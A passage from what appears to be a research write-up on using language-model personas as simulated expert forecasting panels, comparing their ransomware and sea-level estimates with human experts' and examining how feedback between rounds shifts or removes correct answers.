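For the ransomware model, the panels' estimates of probabilities were close to the human experts' estimates, but their estimates of quantities were not always close. The table shows the median second-round estimates for the most capable AI system.

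| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

In Murray and colleagues' original ransomware study, the simulated experts often predicted smaller increases in these quantities than the human experts did. Opus predicted much larger ones. A simulated panel's answer can therefore depend heavily on which model the organiser chooses.

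In the third study, climate scientists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level. For 2050 with high warming, the median was about 65 millimetres for both models and 120 for the scientists. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, since these two agreed while both being far from the experts.

### How the models revised

On the ransomware questions, personas running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. Each panel ran on one model and saw only its own feedback, so there was no particular reason to expect the gap between models to close.

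Lorenz and Fritz also found that the spread of estimates fell between rounds by about 61% in the Opus panel, 25% in the human expert panel and 20% in the GPT-5.1 panel, which had little spread to begin with. They recommend judging uncertainty by the first round's spread and the differences between models rather than by the final spread.

One ransomware question shows how feedback can remove a correct answer. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000. The organisers wanted an estimate based on the $550,000, but the wording also allowed one based on the average across all victims, about $165,000. In each panel, four of the five personas started from the lower figure.

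The Opus panel's feedback included the minimum estimate ($170,000), the mean ($254,000), the maximum ($575,000) and a note that one expert was notably higher. That expert, the only one that had read the question as intended, cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was an outlier. It moved 93% of the way to the mean (a weight of advice of 0.93), even though the mean matched no expert's view. A list of all five answers would have shown four near $175,000 and one at $575,000, which looks much more like two readings of the question than a disagreement about ransoms.

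The written reasons wouldn't have helped, because none of the Opus personas mentioned which figure it had started from. An organiser of a human panel could prevent this by asking people to write down their starting figure and calculation. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the persona that read the question as intended kept its estimate and suggested that the others were answering a different question.

Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question and ran it again. Every first-round estimate for the weakest AI system came within 6% of $550,000.

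### What a trial run on models can show

Repeating the whole ransomware exercise with GPT-5.1 cost about $11 and took 11 minutes. At that price, an organiser could run each of the four versions in the 2-by-2 design fifty times for about $2,200. An organiser can also completely hide a model's previous answer from it by starting a new conversation, which is impossible with a person who remembers their own answer.

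Such a trial run helps find ambiguous questions, misleading summaries and mistakes in the planned analysis, but it will also raise some false alarms. The human experts had all used the $550,000 figure, so the wording that confused the models hadn't confused them.

An organiser can't learn from a trial run with language models how strongly people will respond to a design. Two hundred runs of one model measure that model precisely, but they aren't two hundred independent panelists. Varying the personas adds little. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecasters, the estimates for the malware question changed by 2 to 3 points on average. Using several models is better, but models trained on much of the same text probably share many errors.

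Models may also be anchored for different reasons than people are. A person may stick to an old figure out of pride, or because changing it takes effort, and neither explanation obviously applies to a model. A model may instead follow a number because it has learned from text that panel members usually move toward the group. The two personas that read the ransom question as intended responded to feedback in opposite ways, so even the direction of a result could depend on the model.

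Organisers could test how well trial runs predict human behaviour by running the 2-by-2 design on several models, publishing the results, and then running it on a few hundred people. If the models predicted the size of each effect in several such tests, organisers could use them to choose between designs. For now, models are better suited to finding faults in a questionnaire before experts see it.
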